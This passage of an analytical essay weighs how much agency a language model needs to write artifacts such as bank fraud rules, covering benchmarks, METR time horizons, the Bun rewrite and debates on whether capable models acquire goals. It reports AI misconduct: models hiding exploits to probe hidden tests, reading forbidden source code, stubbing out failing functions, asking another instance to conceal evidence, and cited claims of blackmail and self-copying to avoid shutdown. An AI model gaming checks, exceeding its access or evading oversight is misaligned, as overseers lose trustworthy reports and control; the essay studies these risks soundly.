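| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 26.8% | 23.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 28.1% | 24.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, CLIPPER outperforms standard harnesses. That is clearly true for the two weakest models, which did three to four points better inside it. The strongest free agents had slightly lower error than any model in CLIPPER, but a half-point difference over three runs is weak evidence. The results do show that a cheap model in a tightly constrained harness performs about as well as a frontier model working freely. The cheap model also costs far less, at about $0.04 per rule set against $0.39 to $1.02 for the four larger models that the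 researchers priced.

The free agents often wrote a program to search for rules, instead of writing the rules themselves, and used whatever it found. Several tried to download an existing rule learner, although the prompt discouraged this, and the researchers had to detect and correct those runs. The free agents made many more choices than CLIPPER's model did but had roughly the same error rate.

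CLIPPER was tested on tables with at most 2,000 training examples, and at that size the old search method beat every version of CLIPPER when given all the data. A bank with millions of past payments may not need a language model to find rules in its tables. The model has a larger advantage when data is scarce, as with a new kind of attack, and when the cases are text. On five sets of messages and reviews, CLIPPER's error with 750 examples was 14.8%, against 26.0% for the old method, which used only which words each text contained. The model may have been trained on these public datasets, but CLIPPER's error was also lower, 6.9% against 8.4%, on one whose labels appeared after the model's training ended.

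### Half a million lines

A large artifact might need much more planning than a set of ten rules. The best-documented large case is Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. The translation took 11 days, about 50 automated workflows, and 690 million tokens of output, and would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner created Bun, which Anthropic bought in 2025, so he is an interested party.

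Sumner made the two large decisions himself, which were to convert everything at once and to have the new code mirror the old line by line, leaving improvements for later. He and the model spent about three hours working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and the model wrote the answers into a guide. Another workflow identified which code was responsible for freeing the memory used by each piece of stored data. He then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

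Each workflow was a loop in which one copy of the model did a piece of work, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies ran at once. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, an outside account, reports that the first full draft took about two days. None of that code worked yet. The next job was to fix some 16,000 compiler errors, and then the failing tests. Bun's tests are written in neither the original language nor Rust, so they could be run on the new version unchanged. They contain over a million individual checks. The team merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms.

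The model made mistakes that its instructions didn't rule out. Two minutes into the full run, copies of the model began running commands that set aside or erased one another's unsaved work. Later, when Sumner asked for all the components to compile, the model replaced the functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Both times, he had the model change the workflow's instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. He says he spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and reading their output.

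Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers about a year, but that figure exaggerates how far ahead any copy of the model had to plan. Most of the work was translating separate files, and the old code completely specified what each new one had to do. Debugging, where fixing one error exposed another, was harder. The model also did some of the organising, since Sumner asked it to write several of the workflows. Still, a person chose the order of the phases, and compiler and test results determined most of the tasks within them.

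The results were only as good as those checks. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, features that worked before the translation and broke after it. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one kind of check runs in every version of a Zig program, but its Rust equivalent is left out of the version that users get. In one place, leaving it out also removed a step the program needed.

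### What METR's time horizons measure

The usual measure of this kind of ability is the *50% time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR times people on most of the tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%. For OpenAI's o3, in 2025, the horizon was about 110 minutes.

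METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it tracks these figures, explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can act on its own in the world, as people often assume. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an automatic check scores the result. This is design work, and a model that does it well can write, test and repair programs over many dependent steps, which is what a generator does.

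In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker, at 16 hours or more, and noted that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that the update adds much longer tasks, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but the exact numbers matter less here than the size of the jump past 16 hours. They are also complicated by cheating, since METR (2026) found in June that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's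 attempts to exploit the tests.

METR relied on a handful of difficult tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR (2026) lists five, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. That task is almost a pure case of a frontier model producing an artifact.

METR does not count solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. By that standard, much of the Bun translation was a large number of short tasks. Agentic-imodels involved far less code but may have been the longer task for any single copy of the model, since each attempt built on a record of the earlier ones.

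Critics think the horizons overstate what models can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from internal data at OpenAI and Google that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, he says, the horizon on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR concedes part of this, having found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

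Writing fraud rules that score well on a bank's payments from last year is close to the clean work in METR's tests, so a frontier model's measured ability probably carries over. Deciding how many honest customers the bank may inconvenience to stop one fraud is closer to the messy work, and the bank should be least willing to delegate that decision.

### Gwern's argument for letting the model choose

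So far, good tools seem to remove much of the planning a generator would otherwise have to do. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a general reason to expect the opposite. It responds to a proposal, much like design-time confinement, to build "tool AIs" that only supply information and leave all the acting to people.

Part of his answer is that people slow a system down, and the faster the rest of it gets, the larger their share of the total time. If a human check takes up half the time of each decision, no improvement elsewhere can make the process more than twice as fast. In the Bun project, for example, the translation took about 6,500 commits (saved sets of changes). Five minutes of human attention for each would have taken roughly 540 hours, or 22 days without sleep, which is twice as long as the whole project took. Sumner couldn't approve every change and keep his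 schedule, so copies of the model did most of the checking, and he read a good deal of the code himself.

The more original part of the argument is that acting makes a system better even at purely informational work. A system learns more if it can choose what to compute, which data to study, how long to keep thinking and which experiment to run next. Suppose the bank knows that payments from a certain merchant are all fraudulent above some cut-off and all honest below it, but doesn't know the cut-off. It has 1,000 of these payments sorted by size, and an analyst can investigate any of them. A system that chooses which payment to ask about can start in the middle, discard half the range after each answer and find the cut-off in about ten questions. A system that receives payments at random may need most of the thousand to be as precise. In Gwern's more general version of this toy case, the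 number of examples needed for an error rate ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

He adds a short proof that agents can never be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing but answer, as a tool does, so its options include all of the tool's, and its best option is at least as good as the tool's best. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon to make up for what it loses by exploring. He also grants that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

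The evidence from artifact writing partly supports him. Writing one rule at a time, with a score after each, beat making a single request. The agents in the Agentic-imodels loop chose their own experiments and found programs that combined accuracy and readability better than the existing methods. The strongest models did well with complete freedom.

But the proof is about the best possible use of freedom, and a real model may use it badly. Nothing stopped Flash-Lite, as a free agent, from writing one rule at a time and checking each against the data. It would then have matched its own score inside CLIPPER, but it did more than three points worse. RuleChef, a rival system that lets a model revise its whole rule set over as many as 15 rounds, shows the same problem. Kumar and colleagues ran it with Flash-Lite on sorting customers' questions to a bank into five categories. With 200 training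 examples its error was 39.7%, against 8.0% for CLIPPER, because after a few revisions the model usually replaced its rules with one very broad pattern per category. (The comparison comes from CLIPPER's makers, although they used RuleChef's own script and settings.)

Choosing its own queries also helped the model less than being given the right facts. In one version of CLIPPER, the model could ask how many frauds and honest payments a draft rule would cover. In another, the harness listed the best single condition for each column, computed from all the data.

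Gwern's argument shows that something in the process should choose what to look at next, but that need not be the language model generating the artifact. One of his examples is boosting, which concentrates on the cases a system still gets wrong. In CLIPPER, the harness does this with a formula from the 1990s. In the Bun project, the compiler's error list did a similar job. A bank can keep most of the benefit Gwern describes while leaving the choices to code that has no goals and that an auditor can read.

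Choosing which experiments to run on the outside world is hard to move into a harness. For example, a bank that blocks a payment often never learns whether it was fraudulent. To find out, it would have to let some suspicious payments through, and choosing which ones is an experiment on real customers. A generator confined to past data can't run such experiments, so by Gwern's reasoning its rules should end up somewhat worse than those of a system that can. The bank could make up part of the difference by letting through a small random share of flagged payments and giving the generator the results, without letting it choose the payments.

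### What sets the amount of agency

The agency needed to write an artifact depends less on its size than on how interdependent its parts are and whether something outside the model records those dependencies. The Bun translation was enormous, but the old program served as a blueprint for every file. For a new system of the same size without a blueprint, someone would have to invent the design and keep it consistent while thousands of pieces changed. Sumner's account gives little reason to think his loops could have done that alone.

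The search space also affects how much searching the model has to do. If the possible answers are conditions on known columns, a conventional program can search them, and with enough data it does better than the model. The model can still help by using the meaning of the columns. If the answer may be any program, as in Agentic-imodels, no simple procedure can list the candidates, so the model has to generate ideas, compare them and keep track of what failed. Translation into Rust is unusual because there are a vast number of possible programs, but the old code rules out nearly all of them.

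Feedback probably matters most. A fast, reliable check after every small step lets a generator work without a long plan, because it reveals a mistake before much else depends on it. When the check only approximates what people want, the generator needs its own judgement, or it optimizes for the check instead. In some of the Agentic-imodels runs, the programs scored well on the readability tests the agent could see and much worse on the hidden ones. Fraud detection falls between these cases. A program can be scored quickly on past payments, but disputes take weeks to arrive, and a customer who was wrongly blocked may never complain.

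So a bank that wants fraud rules doesn't need a long-horizon agent. It can run a cheap model in a harness for a fixed number of rounds, with each call producing only one rule. The cheap model is the weaker generator that Bengio and colleagues call for in their redundancy argument, and on this evidence the bank would lose little accuracy. There is no comparable evidence that a weak model in such a harness could build a large system from scratch or search a space nobody can describe.

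However, banks may use more planning and search than they need. Building a harness like CLIPPER requires knowledge of rule learning, whereas handing the whole job to a frontier model takes one paragraph of instructions and about a dollar. A reliable score makes the second option more tempting because it also lets people leave an agent running overnight. A design-time rule permits both options, and the easier one gives the generator far more agency than the task requires.

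## Does skill at long design tasks come with goals of the model's own?

If a bank hands the whole job to a frontier model, the model can work towards a target for hours, find out why a draft failed and try another way. Some researchers think this skill is nearly the same thing as having goals. If they are right, the model that writes the best rules may also be the one most likely to have goals the bank didn't give it.

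### Soares's argument

The best-known version comes from Nate Soares, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. He was answering people who thought language models had refuted those warnings, because the models were capable and didn't seem to want anything. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that these were more or less the same fact. His argument has four premises:

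1. A long-horizon task means bringing about a particular, hard-to-reach outcome in a large world that keeps producing obstacles nobody foresaw.
2. A system that drifts to a new target at each obstacle will rarely reach the one it started with, so a system that succeeds reliably must keep returning to the same target.
3. Returning to a target whatever gets in the way is what it means to want something "in the behaviorist sense".
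4. The target a system returns to need not be the one its developers trained it on, or the one its user asked for.

The third premise is a definition, and Soares makes no claim about inner feelings. Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people would begin to speak of a blender's goals if it ejected the oranges inside it, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself in.

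He admits that he gives the fourth premise even less support than the others. His example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. The use of birth control showed that humans had never been pursuing descendants as such. The danger comes from combining the premises. If people notice that a skilled system has the wrong goal and try to switch it off, they become another obstacle for it to get around.

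Design work fits the first two premises only in part. A generator meets many obstacles, but most are compiler errors and failed tests. The second premise doesn't specify which part of the system has to do the returning. When the agent in the Agentic-imodels loop stopped, a script prompted it to continue, and a file listed the scores to beat. In CLIPPER, the harness selects the payments that still need attention. Ordinary code therefore supplied some of the persistence that Soares describes.

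A commenter under Soares's post made this point in general terms. Examining the language model alone may reveal no worrying goal, but the model together with the software that keeps prompting it may well pursue one. The commenter argued that harder problems create pressure to give the combined system more freedom to remove obstacles, so a dangerous system could emerge even if nobody trained a network with goals about the world.

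### Does the target come from the prompt?

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that Soares was using "want" in two senses. A system may be very good at answering "which action would get the most X?" without caring about X. If it gives equally good advice when asked about Y instead, the target came from the prompt, and whoever writes the prompt controls it. Arguments for catastrophe depend on a stronger kind of wanting, which people can neither control nor test. Christiano thought Soares's argument seemed persuasive mostly because it switched between the two senses.

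The bank can test this objection by asking the model separately for rules that stop as much fraud as possible and rules that block as few honest customers as possible. If the model takes its target from the prompt, the first set will be strict and the second lenient. If both sets favour the same merchants and nothing in the data explains it, the bank has some evidence that the model has a goal that persists when its instructions change.

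Another commenter pointed out that a chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop a person who tips over the board. Soares's defenders replied that he claims only that a system must want *something*, not that it must want the particular thing it is working on. They expect a system that can answer hard and varied questions to have goals, and they doubt that answering questions would be the main one. They may be right, but nothing in the exchange establishes it.

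Soares makes a stronger argument about the size of plans. In a comment quoted in the discussion, he argued that nobody can write out a full plan for a large and chaotic world in advance. A full plan for a biology research programme, for example, would need a branch for every possible result, including the thinking that the result would prompt. A useful plan must therefore either contain a reasoner that runs as events happen or come piece by piece from a reasoner that keeps learning what has happened.

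A rule set is this kind of advance plan. The eBay rules stayed useful over seven months of replayed payments, so fraud seems simple enough for such a plan to work for a while. When the plan stops working, the bank has the two options in Soares's argument. It can let the artifact call the model, as the invoice version of Compiled AI did, or it can keep going back to the generator.

One commenter replied that going back to the model is harmless. If the bank asks for a good next step each time, the model may want only to give a good answer, however long the project lasts. The commenter accepted that the model has some wants but added that "for danger, it seems the horizon of want matters a lot", which seems right. A generator that wants its draft to score well for the next two hours can cheat during that time, but that goal gives it no reason to defend the rules it wrote in March.

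### A planner that recommends itself

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* gives a shorter argument. Suppose someone asks a planning system for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they control. The planning system is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable. For almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the planner into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the planner, the better this plan becomes. This step need not be explicit. The plan could copy the planner's software into another system as a side effect, or lead its owners to consult the planner constantly and always follow its advice.

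A generator could make its artifacts depend on a model without having any goals of its own. In the invoice experiment, artifacts that called a model on each invoice did far better than artifacts that used fixed patterns. Engineers chose to add those calls, but a generator rewarded only for extraction accuracy would have had the same reason to add them. A bank can block this kind of dependence by rejecting any artifact that contains a model call, but a rule set that needs constant repair by the generator that wrote it would pass that check.

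The obvious objection is that Armstrong's planner was already an agent. He says the system gets there "without a hint of agency", but he describes a system that ranks plans by their effects on the world, treats itself as one of the means and, depending on its preferences, might hide its purpose. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, it already has intelligence and goal-directedness and lacks only affordances. On this reading, Armstrong shows that it is hard to confine a system with goals to giving advice, but not that a system without goals would acquire them.

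Commenters also argued that a tool does nothing by default, and that one told to "do x and stop" would not create agents that carry on. Armstrong answered that a system that suggests a plan and stops can still suggest one that would turn it into an agent. This is correct, but it depends on what counts as a plan. CLIPPER's generator can return only a short function that tests a few columns of a table, and no such function can give the generator a new job. If the bank instead asks for whatever system would stop the most fraud, the generator can propose itself as that system. Restricting the form of the answer rules this out, even if no one knows what goals the model has.

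### Drexler's reply

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, rejects the assumption that capable systems will have drives like those of living things. Evolution selected whole organisms, and any that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything else that animals do. AI developers select parameters, network designs and training methods for how well the resulting system performs tasks, not for the system's own survival. He compares this to breeding domestic animals to be useful and pleasing to people.

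He argues that the default is *responsive agency*, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a prompt or a role. In his view, training by reward doesn't change this, because training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. He also argues that long projects can rely on stored knowledge and skills without a lasting "self" that wants to continue.

Drexler proposes a structured workflow, much like his earlier open agency model, as an alternative to autonomous agents. He thinks it can scale to the largest projects, and that a smarter system would improve every role in it. A model used only at design time has the drafting role in this workflow.

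He allows for exceptions. Language models learn from text by and about people who seek power and fear death, and some contexts can bring out those patterns. Reinforcement learning in an environment, designs with persistent goals, and commercial pressure can also produce goal-directed behaviour. He calls the result *contingent agency* and thinks developers can address it through training, design and governance, because it comes from particular choices rather than from intelligence itself.

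Critics have raised several objections to the reply. The day after the essay appeared, John Clark said on a mailing list that AI systems had already used blackmail to avoid shutdown, copied themselves to other servers and hidden the evidence, but he named no studies. Drexler could attribute such cases to imitation or particular training choices, but a bank would still have a problem if its generator hid evidence.

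Clark also argued that any intelligent system would see that it can't achieve anything while switched off. This is a form of the *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that self-preservation and resources help with almost any goal, so capable systems will tend to seek them whatever their final goals are. The thesis is the main objection to the argument from evolution. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich on what natural selection implies about AI, describes the objection but leaves it outside the paper's scope. Drexler answers that the thesis applies only to systems that pursue final goals, as opposed to reasoning about them.

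Thorstad (2026) gives him some support on different grounds. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* examines the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity.

Boudry later defended Drexler's position in *What Does AI Want?*, which distinguishes two meanings of "goal": the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which hold in every context, and the narrow, temporary targets of programmed systems. Without a prompt, he writes, a language model will sit there forever. A reader replied that agents now pursue goals for about an hour at a time, that this duration keeps growing, and that agents with coherent goals over long periods will probably arrive soon.

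*How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an admiring essay, lists questions that Drexler leaves open, including what happens when people want agents anyway. Drexler doesn't claim that people won't want them. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as anticipating that dangerous superintelligent agents "could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

His case against animal-like drives seems strong, but Soares's argument requires only that a system keep returning to a target for as long as a task lasts. Developers select for that when they reward models for finishing long tasks. So the disagreement that matters for a generator is over what the target is, how long it lasts and whether the prompt can change it.

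### Three kinds of unwanted pursuit

Records of models at design work can settle some of this, if one keeps apart three kinds of behaviour that people often call "misaligned":

- *Gaming the score* means pursuing the assigned score by means that the person who set it would reject. The bank's generator would be doing this if its rules simply listed the fraudulent payments in the test file.
- *Carrying a goal across tasks* means favouring the same outcome in task after task, whatever the prompts ask for. The generator would be doing this if it protected one group of merchants when writing rules, again when writing tests, and again when summarising results for an analyst.
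- *Acting outside the task* means using access or changing things that the task doesn't cover. The generator would be doing this if it edited the payment records while it was supposed to be writing rules.

A single incident can involve more than one of these, since a model may act outside its task to raise its score. But they call for different precautions. Hidden tests catch score-gaming, comparisons between tasks can reveal a persistent goal, and restricted access limits what a model can do outside its task.

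### Gaming the score

There is plenty of evidence of score-gaming in design work. The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated on its suite of software tasks in June 2026. METR defines cheating as raising performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

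The model's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The middle row is the most informative about where the cheating happened, because METR detected cheating in every run of several of its informative long tasks, and discarding those runs left it with no data for them.

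This partly supports Soares, because Sol kept returning to a target despite obstacles, and that target differed slightly from the one METR had set. But the target lasted only as long as the task, and METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, shows how this happens when a model has hours to work. Its auditors examined 20 tasks. In 15 of them, at least one run included an attempt to cheat, and in 10 the auditors classed at least one run as an exploit. One run in many was enough to mark a task, so these counts don't measure how often a model cheats. No exploit earned any reward. Some attempts took more than 30 or 40 steps, such as an attack through a build script, which runs automatically when the program is compiled. The attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest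 work on the same task.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the flaws in agent-written programs that get past the tests the agent can see. It gave coding agents 30 programs to build, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel, each with a written specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combined the features in ways the specification already required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might check one query that does both. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed, so a program built honestly and competently should have a gap near zero.

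Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden test scores varied widely. For tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. The gap at the 90th percentile (larger than in nine runs out of ten) grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

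Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which overstates how much of it is gaming. A model whose features don't work together may simply lack the skill to do better, and the weaker models did have larger gaps. One agent was almost certainly gaming the tests, though. It had to build a compiler and instead produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

The case for using a weaker model as the generator is that it is less skilled at deception or hacking, but its visible test results are also a poorer guide to whether the artifact works. The bank's rule sets are tiny by SpecBench's standards, so this may matter little for fraud rules but a great deal for anything larger.

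People who run generators already expect some gaming of tests. Singh and colleagues told their agents not to hard-code the answers to the readability tests instead of building a real model, and used hidden tests partly to check for this.

### Beyond the score

There is much less evidence of the other two behaviours in design work. In some of METR's examples, the model did go beyond the task by extracting hidden source code it had no permission to read. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment, and a raised rate of attempts to deceive or to get around restrictions. The incidents outside test environments are more serious, and they bear on development at AI companies.

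In the Bun translation, copies of Fable erased one another's unsaved work, but this looks like a mistake in handling shared files. Side effects like this don't by themselves show that a model has goals outside its task.

None of these studies shows a model carrying a goal from one design task to the next. Asking another instance to conceal evidence comes closest, because the effort extends beyond a single instance, but a model could do that just to get through its current task. METR finds it reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. It adds that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to evade detection.

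That reassurance is limited because METR's tests focused on what the model could do and examined alignment (whether it does what people intend) much less. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says the review changed no conclusions. In addition, a benchmark that scores each task separately will not detect a goal that the model pursues across many tasks.

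A direct test would vary the task and check whether the same preference recurs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes part of the necessary method. Its researchers alter an agent's environment in controlled ways, give it tasks with several goals, and combine evidence from its actions with *probing*, a way of looking for information in the network's internal activity. Such tests usually start from a candidate goal and compare the agent's actions with the best possible ones for that goal, so they are better suited to measuring how reliably a model pursues a known goal than to discovering an unsuspected one.

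The bank's Monday-and-Tuesday experiment has the same weakness, because it can reveal a bias only in the features someone thinks to compare. METR also saw Sol reason at length about its evaluation environment, so a model might recognise the experiment and behave well during it. The bank gets a better test by comparing real requests from different departments without announcing the comparison.

Memory between sessions would make it easier for a model to pursue a goal over time. A model that starts each request afresh can show the same bias every time, because its training is the same, but it can't follow up on what it did last week. The Agentic-imodels agent could follow up on its earlier attempts within a run, because it read a file of them. If a bank keeps such a file for its generator and calls the generator back every week, the generator could pursue one aim through many versions of the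 rules.

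## How often must an artifact be rewritten, and when does that amount to running the model?

A bank that has the model rewrite its rules every week gives the model more influence over customers than a bank that does so once a year. How often the bank has to do this depends on how quickly the rules stop working and how much each new version costs.

Fraud rules go stale because, as *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) notes, customers buy differently over time and fraudsters adapt their techniques. A company can also make a model outdated by changing its own policies. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, tested retraining schedules partly on loans from LendingClub, which changed its lending criteria between 2012 and 2016, so a model trained on earlier borrowers was later applied to a different group.

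Researchers distinguish *concept drift*, a change in the relationship between a case and the right answer, from *covariate shift*, in which that relationship holds but the mix of cases changes. In concept drift, a payment pattern that was harmless in March might be typical of fraud by June. Rules that were right about every kind of payment still work after covariate shift, but rules that were right only about the common kinds may not.

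### How quickly fraud detectors decay

*Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) measured how models' performance decayed on 6.5 million real cases from the French banking group BPCE. Each case was a newly added account number, and the models had to predict whether anyone would use it for a fraudulent transfer within 30 days. About one in a thousand was fraudulent. The researchers trained each model on data from September to November 2021 and tested it monthly from January to August 2022. They left one copy frozen and retrained another every month on the latest three months of labelled cases.

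The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector catches a lot of fraud with few false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.1, and a perfect detector 100.

| Model | January | March | May | August | Eight-month average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, frozen | 7.39 | 12.01 | 4.71 | 6.23 | 6.83 |
| Decision tree, retrained monthly | 7.39 | 14.68 | 10.74 | 19.83 | 11.87 |
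| XGBoost, frozen | 15.68 | 33.76 | 19.48 | 22.55 | 19.92 |
| XGBoost, retrained monthly | 15.68 | 32.04 | 22.85 | 28.92 | 23.41 |

The decision tree is the closest of these to a rule set, since it reaches each decision through at most six yes-or-no questions. By August the frozen tree scored less than a third of what the retrained one did. XGBoost, which combines many trees and is hard to read, lost less from being frozen. But XGBoost retrained on only the latest month averaged 19.15, slightly worse than the frozen copy, probably because a single month contains only about 500 frauds.

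Detectors decay much less on other fraud data. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained a detector on the first 60% of a public set of card payments and applied it to four later periods. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last. But this detector had learned without fraud labels and was weak from the start. The share of fraud also varied between periods, which affects the score. A conventional classifier trained on labelled payments from the same early period showed no significant drop. Dasari rejected the same dataset because the payments changed but models trained on the older ones did not reliably get worse.

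Card-fraud teams often assume that their models go out of date quickly. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes updating models every night as a common choice, and the payments company Stripe announced in 2018 that it was training and evaluating new fraud models daily, according to Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*. Those models are trained conventionally rather than written by a language model, but a bank that wants new rules every day would also run its generator daily.

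### The best interval

Suppose each new version costs *c* dollars, and the loss from stale rules grows steadily, so that *t* days after a rewrite the bank loses *a* × *t* dollars a day more than it would with fresh rules. Over an interval of *T* days, that loss adds up to *aT*²/2. Adding the cost of one rewrite and dividing by *T* gives the average cost per day:

c/T + aT/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + a/2, is zero, which gives

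T* = √(2c/a).

Let *a* be 4 dollars per day squared, so each day without a rewrite adds $4 to the daily loss. If a version costs $200, because an analyst spends two hours reviewing it at $100 an hour, T* is √(400/4) = 10 days. The bank's average cost is then $40 a day, half from rewriting and half from staleness. If a version costs $2, T* is √(4/4) = 1 day and the average cost is $4 a day.

As rewriting gets cheaper, it happens more often, which moves the generator closer to live operation even if nobody at the bank intends that. A hundredfold drop in cost makes rewriting ten times as frequent.

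The cheap model in CLIPPER produced a rule set for about four cents, so nearly all of the $200 goes to review. The interval T* shrinks when the bank makes review cheaper. If the bank dropped review entirely, T* would be about 3.4 hours.

In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) add other costs, such as collecting and cleaning data, deploying and maintaining the model, and the risk that comes with any new version, and drop the assumption of steady decay. They prove that the cheapest schedule over *T* periods contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, and L is the most that one period of fresher data can change the error rate. In the bank's terms, α/L is c/a, so with a $200 review √(α/L) is about 7.1. Over eight days the bound rules out rewriting.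 Over 30 days it allows up to 22 rewrites, while the simple formula gives about three, so the bound is mainly useful for showing when rewriting isn't worth it.

A bank with good records doesn't need to choose a formula. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) builds a table of what every possible decision to retrain or keep a model would have cost over a past period. The bank could do the same for last year and find the schedule that would have cost least.

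The formula also assumes that each new version starts fully up to date. At BPCE, the bank identified most frauds within a few days and labelled the remaining cases as genuine after 30. If the newest usable data is *D* days old, every version starts *D* days stale, and the average cost becomes c/T + aT/2 + aD. The best interval stays the same because rewriting more often doesn't reduce the last term. If *D* is five days, the delay costs $20 a day, five times all the other costs combined when a version costs $2. At that price, the bank gains more from giving the generator fresher data than from calling it more often, and fresher data also brings the generator closer to live cases.

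### How far tokens would let the bank go

Trooskens and colleagues found that writing a program takes as many tokens as about 17.4 direct calls to the model. At 1,000 payments a day, the program could therefore be rewritten about 57 times a day, or once every 25 minutes, before the rewriting used more tokens than a model judging every payment. The table assumes the same token costs and two hours of review per version.

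| Arrangement | Payments per version | Tokens per day | Review per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite every 10 days | 10,000 | 960 | 12 minutes |
| Rewrite daily | 1,000 | 9,600 | 2 hours |
| Rewrite hourly | 42 | 230,400 | 48 hours |
| Rewrite every 24 minutes | 17 | 566,400 | 118 hours |
| Model judges each payment | No versions | 552,000 | None |

At the 24-minute interval, the bank would need 15 analysts working eight-hour shifts just to review rules. If it reviewed one version at a time, it would finish only 12 a day. Dasari found this kind of queue in simulation. When retraining and deploying a model took 520 steps but a new one was scheduled every 500, the system skipped every second retraining and made about ten of its planned 20.

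The generator would also have little to learn from at that speed. If 3.5% of payments are fraudulent, as in the public card data, 1,000 payments contain 35 frauds, fewer than one for each of the 59 versions. The bank wouldn't know about most of those frauds yet.

The token limit depends heavily on the job. Agentic-imodels used about 150,000 tokens per working program, which would allow fewer than four rewrites a day at 1,000 daily payments. A bank with a million payments a day could rewrite one of Trooskens and colleagues' simpler programs every second and a half. Tokens would therefore hardly limit how often a large bank could rewrite simple rules, and the only real limit would be review.

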